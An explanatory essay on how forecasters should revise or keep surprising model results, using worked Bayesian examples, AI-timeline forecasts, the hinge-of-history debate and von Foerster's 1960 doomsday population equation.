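# How forecasters revise or keep extraordinary conclusions drawn from their models

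## What is an extraordinary conclusion, and what can a forecaster do with one?

A forecasting model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually equations or a computer simulation, that turns what a forecaster knows or guesses about the present into a prediction. Central banks use such models to forecast growth and inflation, weather services to forecast rain, and retailers to forecast next month's sales. A smaller group of researchers builds them to forecast transformative technology, meaning technology that would change the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of their recent work is about artificial intelligence (AI).

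Sometimes a model gives a result that its own builder finds hard to believe. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted an equation to twelve thousand years of world economic output, and the equation reached infinity around 2047. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, naively extrapolated a recent speed-up at the AI company Anthropic and got superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task) within a year. It can be a mistake either to believe such a result because the arithmetic checks out or to find a reason to dismiss it.

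### What goes into a model and what comes out

Suppose an analyst in a city transport office wants to know when the city will have a million delivery robots, about one per resident. The city had 250 robots a year ago, had 500 six months ago and has 1,000 today.

Her inputs are the starting number and the doubling time. Her structure is the rule that connects them, which here is that the number keeps doubling at a constant interval: N(t) = 1,000 × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. The model output is what the equation gives for those inputs before she adds any judgement of her own. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so if d is six months, the output is about five years.

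She isn't sure about d, though. Say she gives a 40% chance to four months, 25% to six months and 35% to twelve. A computer can draw one of these values at random using her probabilities, work out the date, and repeat this thousands of times. Each simulated future is a rollout, and the tally of rollouts is a probability distribution over dates: 40% at three years and four months, 25% at five years, and 35% at ten. When the event is an AI milestone, forecasters call this distribution a timeline.

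The median is the date by which the probability reaches one half, here five years. The mode is the most likely date, here three years and four months. A headline that gave only the median would leave out the 35% chance of waiting ten years. Some modellers also report a single run with every input at its median, and when a model has many inputs, the result can be far from the median of the rollouts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several newspapers, including the Guardian, that mixed these numbers up by comparing the group's old modal year with a newer model's run on median inputs.

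However many rollouts she runs, they all use the same doubling rule. Roodman makes this point about his own simulations, which varied the random events of history and the fitted numbers but did not account for uncertainty about the model's structure. Thompson and Smith (2019) argue in *Escape from model-land* that anyone who reads simulation frequencies as real-world probabilities is making an unstated expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect. Their example of better practice comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate models produced a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel's experts, many of whom had worked on those models, gave only about a two-thirds chance that the real temperature would fall inside it. Their judgement raised the chance of a temperature outside the range from one in ten to about one in three without any change to the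 models' equations.

An all-things-considered forecast is the number a forecaster states after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. The adjustment can go either way. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his median for an Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model's output. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks was a year and a half earlier than the output, because the model didn't include automation of hardware research or of the wider economy. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed published timelines, sorted them into model-based and judgement-based ones, and it helps to know which kind a given date is.

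### Extraordinary or impossible

An extraordinary conclusion is a model result that the model's builder or audience would have thought very unlikely before seeing the model. Suppose an analyst would have put the chance of a million robots within five years at 2% before she built her model, and the model puts it at 65%. The gap between those two figures makes the result extraordinary. The same result would not surprise someone who already expected robots to be everywhere by then.

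A result can also be surprising because it is less dramatic than the forecaster expected. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a model that implied slower progress than he intuitively expected.

A result is impossible, not just extraordinary, if it contradicts logic or a firmly established physical limit, whatever anyone expected. After twenty years, the robot equation gives a quadrillion robots, which is more than three million per square metre if the city covers 300 square kilometres. Roodman's infinity is also impossible. Growth in his equation speeds up so fast that it reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time blow-up.

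An impossible output proves that the model's structure fails somewhere between now and the date in question, but it doesn't show when. The doubling rule might hold for five years and break in the seventh, so the analyst can't dismiss the forecast of a million robots just because the same rule later gives a quadrillion. She also can't vouch for the million just because it is possible. People often say "impossible" when they mean "I find this extraordinary", and a fair test is to ask them which limit the result would break.

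### What the analyst can do with her million robots

She has roughly six options, and nothing stops her from combining them.

She can accept the output and announce a 65% chance within five years. This is reasonable if she has checked the inputs and found them sound, if the doubling rule has predicted counts that weren't used to fit it, and if her 2% was only a hunch. Kokotajlo did something close to this when he decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly went with the model. Acceptance is easiest in what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks, where forecasters can check a model against events repeatedly. In climate-like tasks, the outcome is too far off for repeated checks. The million-robot forecast is climate-like, although the analyst could at least wait six months and see whether the count reaches 2,000. She would be misusing acceptance if she presented the 65% as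 the product of mathematics alone, because she chose the doubling rule.

Or she can change the inputs. She checks the records and learns that a company moved 300 robots in from a neighbouring city last month. Without those, the count rose from 250 to 700 over the year, which means a doubling time of about eight months and a wait of nearly seven years. This is a good correction because the reason for it would stand whichever way the date moved. It would be a bad correction to try out doubling times until the date looked respectable, though the write-up would look just as technical. A doubling time of eighteen months, for example, would give a wait of fifteen years.

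Forecasters can make it harder to steer a model towards a particular date by choosing its inputs blind. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Lifland describes writing down how hard he thought it was for AI to progress from tasks of one length to tasks of another, without knowing what his answers implied for the model's parameters, and only then fitting the parameters to them. This method doesn't correct the intuitions behind the answers. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone with other intuitions might fit the past equally well and get 2045 where Lifland's team had got 2027, and Lifland called that an unavoidable problem for now.

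Changing the structure is more powerful and more dangerous. Constant doubling has no ceiling, so the analyst might switch to an S-curve, in which growth slows as the number of robots N approaches a maximum K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

She sets r so that the robots still double every six months at the start. With the ceiling, K, at two million, the millionth robot arrives in about five and a half years. At 1.1 million it takes nearly seven, and at 900,000 it never arrives. These curves are almost indistinguishable at today's 1,000 robots, so she can't use her data to choose between them, and whether the forecast is "soon" or "never" depends on a value of K she hasn't observed. If she has independent evidence about the ceiling, from kerb space or parcels per household, the new structure is an improvement. If she picked K because "never" sounded sane, she has assumed her conclusion. Roodman sees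 some of this in the economist Robert Solow's growth model, where assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate in effect built in the steady growth Solow wanted, though Roodman also sees in the assumption a certain humility about what drives technology.

She might instead leave the model alone and discount its output by judgement. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that the doubling rule breaks, most likely because the council caps permits, and that in this case she would fall back on her old 2%. With w as the weight she puts on the model:

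P = w × P(model) + (1 − w) × P(otherwise) = 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 2% ≈ 27%

Taking the output at face value means setting w at 1. A forecaster might set it lower because people can know things the model doesn't include. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) justifies adjustments because models capture long-term tendencies, while humans can notice a recent shock and assess its effect. But a broad review, *Forecasting* (2020), cautions that recent random movements attract undue attention and that people then give the long-run pattern too little weight. It also reports that people may discount a computer's forecast when its rationale is less clear to them than their own reasoning. Most of that evidence comes from laboratory studies, so it may not fully apply to professionals. Still, the attention to news that makes judgement useful also seems to lead it into error.

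The weight is also very easy to fudge. Setting w = 0.1 lowers the forecast to about 8%, but a forecaster who chooses a weight without a reason is only restating the old expectation. Writing the reason down helps. The same review finds that requiring people to document their adjustments can reduce gratuitous ones, and *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists undocumented interventions, along with bias and overreaction, among the known risks of manual adjustment.

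A fifth option is to read the output only as a sign of direction. The analyst drops the date, says that robots are multiplying fast, and advises the city to write pavement rules now. Roodman does roughly this when he treats his model's infinity as a hint that the human trajectory is unstable. This makes sense when a model captures a real tendency but leaves out how people would respond to it, which is one of Roodman's reasons. The drawback is that nobody can score the forecast, since "many more robots" is true at both 5,000 and a million. A forecaster can also retreat to direction after any embarrassment, keeping the excitement of the original claim without being accountable for it. Attaching a checkable number, such as 10,000 robots within two years, would fix most of this.

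Finally, she can set the model aside. It rests on three counts from a single year, and she may decide that she can learn nothing from it about a thousandfold rise. Thompson and Smith would partly sympathise, since they think the best available model may still be inadequate for the purpose. In their work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organisations, they consider it useful to tell decision-makers that a forecast is uninformative, so that the decision can be based on something else. In the *Dec 2025 Update*, by contrast, Kokotajlo doesn't trust his timeline model much but uses it because he trusts no other single method more.

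The disagreement depends on what the forecaster would use instead of the model. The analyst would return to her 2%, which also rests on assumptions about robots, though she never wrote them down. That estimate needs defending too. The model was also just as thin before she ran it. If she would have published the same three data points had they given 2050, thinness isn't her real reason for dropping them.

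### Why a revision doesn't reveal its motive

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Belief persistence is keeping a belief after someone has removed or contradicted the evidence for it. An analyst who hopes the robots never come is at risk of motivated reasoning. One who told the mayor last spring that robots were a fad may show belief persistence, even if she has no feelings about robots. Neither bias always favours caution, since a consultant who sells robot strategies has reasons to like the five-year date. The motive may also be unrelated to the date. *Forecasting* notes that adjusting a computer's numbers can give forecasters a sense of ownership or help them justify their role.

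Suppose two analysts publish the same revision, from a six-month doubling time to an eight-month one, and give the same reason, the 300 relocated robots. One of them checks every count before running any model. The other ran the model, disliked the answer, and searched the records until something justified changing it. Because the reason is true and the new date is the same for both, a reader can't tell from the published revision which analyst wrote it.

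The motive behind a single correction doesn't matter if the correction is sound, but motive can still bias a forecast by affecting which errors an analyst looks for. Suppose the original model contains four mistakes, two that each make the date a year too early and two that each make it a year too late, so they cancel and the output is right. An analyst who looks only for reasons to favor a later date will find the first two, fix them properly, and end up two years late, even though every step of her work is correct. An analyst who wants the robots sooner would fix only the other two and end up two years early.

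An unchanged forecast is no easier to interpret than a revised one. A forecaster who keeps her estimate at 2% may have considered the model and found it weak, or may not have considered it at all.

Whether a forecaster revised her model honestly depends on things that are mostly private: the order in which she worked, what she checked and left alone, and whether she would have made the same change if it had moved the date the other way. Forecasters can disclose some of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update Uplift and Revenue* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose inputs. They say they did their best not to look at the results first, except that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before setting some of his inputs. A sceptical reader can use this disclosure to decide which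 inputs to check first, but it can't rule out bias, because someone who has built several versions of a model has a fair idea of which way each input pushes the date.

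## When a model says something incredible, should you doubt the model or your expectations?

Probability theory limits what a forecaster can reasonably believe after a surprising output, whatever her motives or hopes. Usually she should revise both her trust in the model and her belief in the conclusion. How much she should revise each depends on a few numbers that she can try to estimate.

### Running an argument backwards

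An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. The analyst who counted delivery robots makes a valid argument that since the city has 1,000 robots and their number will keep doubling every six months, there will be a million in about five years. If she accepts the conclusion because she accepts the premises, she is reasoning by modus ponens.

The mayor, who is sure those pavements will never hold a million robots, can use the same argument in reverse. If the premises lead to a million robots, and there won't be a million robots, then at least one premise is false. This argument, called modus tollens, is just as valid, so the two of them can't settle their disagreement by checking each other's logic.

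But the mayor can't tell from this reasoning which premise is false. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure of today's count and 50% sure that the doubling will continue, and treats the two as independent. If she then learns that they can't both be true, her confidence in the count should fall only to 82%, while her confidence in the doubling should fall to 9%. She should mostly doubt the premise she trusted less. So it is reasonable to ask anyone who rejects an incredible conclusion which premise they would give up, and whether they thought it was weak before they saw the conclusion.

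### How far each belief should move

In practice neither the premises nor the mayor's expectations are certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a conclusion a 2% chance of being true before she runs her model, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is sound. Suppose also that a sound model reaches the conclusion only if it is true, while a faulty one reaches it 10% of the time, whether or not it is true. She runs the model, and it reaches the conclusion.

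Imagine 10,000 forecasters in her position. For 5,000 of them the model is sound, and since the conclusion is true in 2% of cases, these models give it 100 times. The other 5,000 have faulty models, which give it 500 times, and it happens to be true in 10 of those. That makes 600 forecasters who see the incredible output. Only 100 of them have a sound model, and for 110 of them the conclusion is true:

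P(sound | output) = 100/600 ≈ 17%

P(true | output) = 110/600 ≈ 18%

(The vertical bar means "given".) Her trust in the model should fall from 50% to 17%, so she should now think it is probably broken. Even so, her belief in the conclusion should rise about ninefold, from 2% to 18%.

The analyst's discounting formula works here if w, the weight on the model, is her trust in the model after the surprise. With w at 17%, the formula correctly gives 18%. Using her earlier fifty-fifty trust would give half the weight to the model's output and half to her old view, giving 51%, which is too high. It would also be a mistake to decide that the model is probably wrong and go straight back to 2%.

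Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Belief before | Trust before | How often a faulty model gives this output | Trust after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 50% | 10% | 17% | 18% |
| Faulty models seldom give it | 2% | 50% | 1% | 67% | 67% |
| Faulty models often give it | 2% | 50% | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| More trusted model | 2% | 90% | 10% | 64% | 65% |
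| Less surprising conclusion | 20% | 50% | 10% | 67% | 73% |
| More surprising conclusion | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 1% |

An extraordinary conclusion can raise or lower a forecaster's trust in her model. A sound model reaches the conclusion exactly as often as it is true, so she has to compare the probability she gave it beforehand with how often faulty models reach it. Suppose she gave it a 2% chance. Her trust should fall if faulty models reach it 10% of the time, but rise if they reach it only 1% of the time.

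The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the starting example, the output has a 55% chance if the conclusion is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so the factor is 11. Two people who agree completely about the model should both multiply their odds by 11, but they can still disagree about the conclusion if they started with different probabilities. A person who started at 2% would move to 18%, and a person who started at 20% would move to 73%.

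The number people most often leave out is how often a faulty model would produce such a result, which varies a lot with the kind of output. Any model that compounds growth will produce enormous numbers if its builder forgets a limit, so enormous forecasts are a common error in such models. The rate also goes up if a researcher tries ten versions and publishes the most striking. Forecasters can estimate it roughly by running the same method on data from earlier decades and counting how often it would have predicted something comparable that then didn't happen.

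### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

The same problem affects calculations that look watertight. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered scientific reports that put a very low probability on a catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Such a figure is really the probability of the catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability a reader wants is:

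P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the report's figure of about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the report estimated. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong, so a more precise version of the same calculation would be almost useless.

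If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same allowance would have changed it only to about 9.99%. Possible flaws matter most for probabilities near zero or one, and Ord and colleagues note that the effect is the same at both ends. The analyst's simulation is at the upper end. All her rollouts reached a million robots by year ten, so the output was 100%, but she also gave the doubling rule a 60% chance of breaking. If she thinks the robots would still have a 5% chance of reaching a million after it broke, her forecast for year ten should be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 5%, or 43%.

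The formula therefore counts against extreme confidence on both sides of an argument about transformative technology. A modeller can't become nearly certain just by running more simulations of the same model. A sceptic who calculates that the chance of an economic transformation is one in a million is also relying on an argument that may be flawed.

The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all got the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. Retraction catches only serious and noticeable errors, so this is a lower bound on how often arguments are flawed. The paper also cites higher error rates, about 11% for statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and around 88% in audits of working spreadsheets.

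To make soundness easier to estimate, the paper splits it into an adequate background theory (T), an adequate model given that theory (M) and correct calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A forecaster who gives her economic theory 95%, her model 60% and her code 95% should give the whole argument about 54%. In forecasts of AI progress, the model is probably the weakest of the three, because a general idea about automation can be turned into equations in so many ways. The formula also requires P(X|not A), the probability of X if the argument fails, which is usually harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. A forecaster with little trust in her model is mostly reporting this number, so it deserves more care than it usually gets.

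A reader can never rule out a flaw in an argument, but a second argument for the same conclusion makes one less likely if the two arguments' flaws are independent. In the 2% example, a second model that reached the same conclusion, with the same reliability and unrelated flaws, would raise the forecaster's belief from 18% to 71%. If both models extrapolate the same benchmark scores, she should raise her belief much less, because a flaw in one would probably affect the other.

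### One long chain or many short ones

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distrusts putting everything into one calculation when the stakes are large and the inputs are guesses. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes sequence thinking as breaking a decision into key questions, making a best guess on each, and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the track record of similar plans, and weighing their conclusions. A perspective gets less weight if it is likely to change with more information, however dramatic its conclusion.

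His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both. She halves the vaccine figure for weak evidence and halves it again for doubts about the organisation. She cuts the space figure by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for organisational doubts, expert opinion and a poorer track record. Together, these cuts divide the vaccine estimate by four and the space estimate by 8,000. The space charity still comes out ahead if its raw figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to reach when the calculation includes trillions of future lives.

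A cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one uncertain point in favour of space. The vaccine charity has a more robust calculation, a better organisation, more expert support and a better record, so the cluster thinker chooses it. Karnofsky says the uncertain perspective is "sandboxed", so an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than one that it is ten times as promising.

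Part of his case is that errors in long chains tend to make a plan look better than it is. Someone may have overestimated a probability or forgotten a necessary step, and correcting the error will usually bring her back towards ordinary behaviour. He mentions the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death, which has ten steps that Hanson thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If the chance of one step is really one in 100,000, the calculation is worthless. Karnofsky also points out that when one component of a prediction system differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, a coding error is the likely cause, which is the two-way update again with a high rate for faulty models.

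Karnofsky's cluster thinking often goes with what he calls regression to normality, where stranger conclusions need stronger support. A forecaster who reasons this way risks being slow to recognize anything without precedent. Karnofsky values sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion, because it makes assumptions explicit and allows surprising conclusions to emerge. He prefers cluster thinking for choosing between actions, and he says that people can often use it to reach a decision without settling what they believe.

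A forecaster who has to publish a probability can't just set aside a model's incredible result, but she also has less need to, since a probability can't exceed 100%. If she gives a model 17% weight, it can add at most 17 percentage points to her forecast, however dramatic its output. Huge numbers dominate a calculation when someone multiplies a probability by an enormous benefit or harm. It therefore makes sense to be fairly open to strange forecasts but stricter about strange plans.

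### Arguments you can't refute

Some people go further and refuse to be moved by certain arguments. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and he decided to believe the professors.

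He presents this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments in a field convince you as often as true ones do, being convinced by one has a Bayes factor of 1 and gives you no reason to change your original belief. Failing to find a flaw in an argument is strong evidence for it if you usually find flaws when they exist, but no evidence if you never do.

The policy has an obvious drawback, which Alexander accepts. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to end up as terrorists or homeopaths, but he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He limits his own helplessness to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

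Deferring to experts is harder on transformative AI than on the Bronze Age, because it isn't clear who the experts are. In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that no field of experts was devoted to his claims about AI and this century, so there was no expert consensus for or against them. Someone who wants to defer can still test their own judgement by reading the best case for transformative AI arriving in 2027 and the best case for 2045. If each convinces them until they read the other, then their finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is right. They should stay near their starting estimate, provided they can say where it came from.

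### Do we live at the most important time in history?

A long dispute over what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the hinge of history centres on starting estimates. If people alive today can shape billions of years of civilisation, they live at an extraordinary time. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues that this claim is too extraordinary to believe.

He calls a time influential if a unit of resources spent directly then, rather than invested, can do a lot of expected good. He disputes the claim that people today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He begins by assuming that a person's place among all those people is random. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a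 row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

Very unlikely things happen all the time, as MacAskill illustrates with a pack of cards. Any particular shuffled order has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet nobody doubts the order in front of them. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, though, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled them. He calls such a result "fishy", because another plausible explanation makes it likely. He thinks the belief that one lives at the hinge of history is also fishy, because its prior is tiny and poor reasoning would easily produce it. Current events are vivid, and people who want more work on extinction risks have a reason to overstate those risks.

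MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) counts centuries instead of people and starts from a prior of 1 in 100,000 that ours is the most influential. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000, whereas a typical medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides about 3. He then supposes that only one of the past hundred centuries would have given its inhabitants strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the decisive time, which he thinks is generous given the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the two world wars. On that assumption the Bayes factor is at most 100, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

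MacAskill also uses the argument against a particular view of AI. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence, describe its arrival as the event that decides the whole future. MacAskill says this view implies that we live at the most influential time, so anyone who can't believe that must reject the view. But the tiny prior depends on a vast future population, so a person could still expect superintelligence soon and instead give up the assumption that we will have trillions of descendants. Transformative AI could also arrive soon without making this the most influential time, if nobody alive knows how to affect the result.

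Toby Ord, one of the three philosophers behind the one-in-a-billion example, replied in the comments that the result depends mostly on the prior, which he thinks should decline over time. Some decisive events, such as extinction or the permanent victory of one set of values, rule out all later ones. For these he starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that something will happen in the next period if it hasn't happened in the previous n. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord would rather count lives than centuries, and since about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, the chance becomes about 5%. With a variant of the rule that he prefers, it is 2.5%.

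The evidence from one ordinary medical trial can raise a probability of 5% to 14%, but it raises a probability of 1 in 100,000 to only 3 in 100,000.

MacAskill replied that he felt "like a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat". He objected that, under Laplace's rule, the first human should have seen a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live, even knowing that billions would follow. He added that the answer depends on whether one starts counting at the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. And if only three people ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to three quarters, although one of them has to be. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for a trait like strength when the total population is known. He thought MacAskill's method proved too much, because it would almost rule out extinction in the next century before anyone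 had looked at the evidence.

Ord seems right that the prior should decline, and MacAskill largely conceded this. Ord's figure of 5% is much less secure, because switching from centuries to lives multiplied it by a hundred, and a choice about how to measure time shouldn't count as a discovery about the world. But this much doubt about method also rules out a prior as small as MacAskill's, as Ord pointed out. Suppose a reader gives 90% weight to MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 and 10% to Ord's 5%. Her combined prior is about 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. This calculation applies the formula from *Probing the Improbable* to a sceptic's argument.

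With a prior of 0.5%, MacAskill's factor of 100 would raise her probability to 33%. If ten of the past hundred centuries would have seemed decisive to the people living in them, the factor is only 10 and her probability rises to 5%. She would then do better to study how often people have wrongly thought their own time decisive than to argue further about the prior. Other philosophers have criticized other parts of the argument. For example, Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence.

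Karnofsky is cautious about strange conclusions, but his view is closer to Ord's. He had doubted for years that this century could be so important, mainly because the idea seemed too wild. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that the alternatives are wild too. He thinks AI could cause an explosion of productivity by 2100, and civilisation might spread through the galaxy soon after. A more conservative person might expect this to take 500 years, or even 100,000. Even that delay would be less than a pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's history, and people alive today would still be among the first of a staggering number. A sceptic can say that humanity will never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky gives this more than a 50% chance, but he thinks being sure of it would take wild confidence about the limits of technology, human extinction or aliens.

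This is a good reply to anyone who rejects his view only because it is strange, but it gives little support to the claim about this century in particular. A hundred thousand years contain a thousand centuries. If the galaxy's future depends on one of them, the chance that it is ours is about 1 in 1,000 without further evidence. So a person can accept every strange thing in the essay and still expect an ordinary lifetime.

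Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, also arrives at 1 in 1,000. He starts with priors as low as 1 in 10 million and raises them because humanity is so early in its possible history. He puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%, and he accepts that the gap leaves him with a burden of proof. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to his range takes a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430. He tries to supply it with evidence that this century is unusual in other ways. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and serious work on AI is less than a century old. These facts aren't independent, so he can't simply multiply their Bayes factors.

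MacAskill has since changed his view as well. A chapter of his 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is titled "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. The change is smaller than his starting point of 1 in 100,000 suggests, because his overall estimate in 2019, after he had weighed the evidence, was between 0.1% and 1%. He called even that range "very made-up and very unstable". A Bayes factor of 11 is enough to raise a probability from 1% to 10%.

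## What did growth modellers do when their equations predicted infinity?

Growth modellers have been getting predictions of infinite population or output since at least 1960. Some rewrote their equations to remove the infinity. Others treated the prediction as a warning, or looked for evidence of whether growth was heading towards infinity.

### How growth can reach infinity on a definite date

In exponential growth, a population N rises by the same percentage every year:

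dN/dt = aN

The left side is how fast N grows, and a is the growth rate. At 2% a year, N doubles about every 35 years. N eventually passes any given number, but it is finite on every date.

Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises with the population, perhaps because more people have more ideas:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

The growth rate is now aN^k, so k measures how strongly growth responds to size. If k is zero, growth is exponential again. If k is above zero, dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating gives

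N^(−k) = ka(T − t)

where t is time and T is a constant that depends on the starting population. The right side shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero when t equals T. But N^(−k) can only be zero if N is infinite. Rearranging gives the population at any earlier time:

N = [ka(T − t)]^(−1/k)

When k is 1, this becomes N = 1/[a(T − t)], so halving the time left doubles N. If T is 128 years away, N doubles in the first 64 years, again in the next 32, and again in the next 16. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 128 years. A population growing exponentially with a doubling time of 64 years would only quadruple in that time.

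When k is 1, the growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is 1% a year with a century left and 10% with ten years left. A population growing at an ordinary 2% a year would be fifty years from infinity, which is partly why these forecasts are hard to believe when they first appear.

### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied this equation to the human population. They accepted that crowding slows the population growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle, because the flies compete for food. But they argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger group may be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population.

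They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. In the notation used here, k came out at about 1.01. The curve was

N = 179 billion / (T − t)^0.99

with time in years and T at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. It typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%.

The point 0.87 of the way through a year is about 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Roodman suspects that the team first chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other numbers around it (2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

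The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The authors argued that growth had to change. Technology had fed a growing population for a hundred generations, so they expected their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant, and calculated that this meant cutting the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue in cheek and thinks von Foerster clearly didn't expect a doomsday in 2026.

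"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" seems to take its growth curve more seriously than its doomsday. It calculates that Charlemagne could have used the curve to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and it puts its own margin at about ten years. It also runs the curve backwards, which places the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that its assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back, but it sets no similar limit on the years just before 2026.

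The curve did well for about three decades. In 1994, roughly halfway to the predicted doomsday, the real population was still ahead of it, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But the problem was visible earlier in the growth rate. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the curve's rate was only 1.7%. The curve's rate passed 2.1% around 1980, and real growth stayed below it from then on. Yet the total was so far ahead that a 1987 article in *Science*, listed on Stuart Umpleby's website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

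After that, the curve quickly diverged from the real population. It gives 11 billion people for 2010, nearly 27 billion for 2020 and 179 billion for November 2025, while the real population is a little over 8 billion. The date on which the curve reaches infinity, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

The forecast failed because people's behaviour changed long before they ran out of room. Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". United Nations figures that Roodman cites show average births per woman falling from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, not far above the family size the 1960 paper had recommended.

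In 2010, Willms removed the infinity by adding to the equation a ceiling on the number of people the planet can support. The slowdown since 1960 is good evidence against the old curve but weaker evidence for any particular ceiling, because his new equations have five adjustable numbers and are built to level off. The tutorial *End of the world in 2026?* instead lets readers move doomsday to about 2100, change the exponent, and still get a reasonable fit. The original margin of five and a half years therefore depended on having the right equation.

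### Roodman tries to soften the infinity

Roodman's study covers economic output instead of population because he thinks output better indicates the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion, or $400 for each of 4 million people, a standard estimate of subsistence income in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. The first two observations are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine. Since the ancient figures are rough, he gives them about a third of the weight of modern ones.

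A smooth curve like von Foerster's fits these numbers very well. Extended into the future, it reaches $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later, and goes to infinity in 2047.

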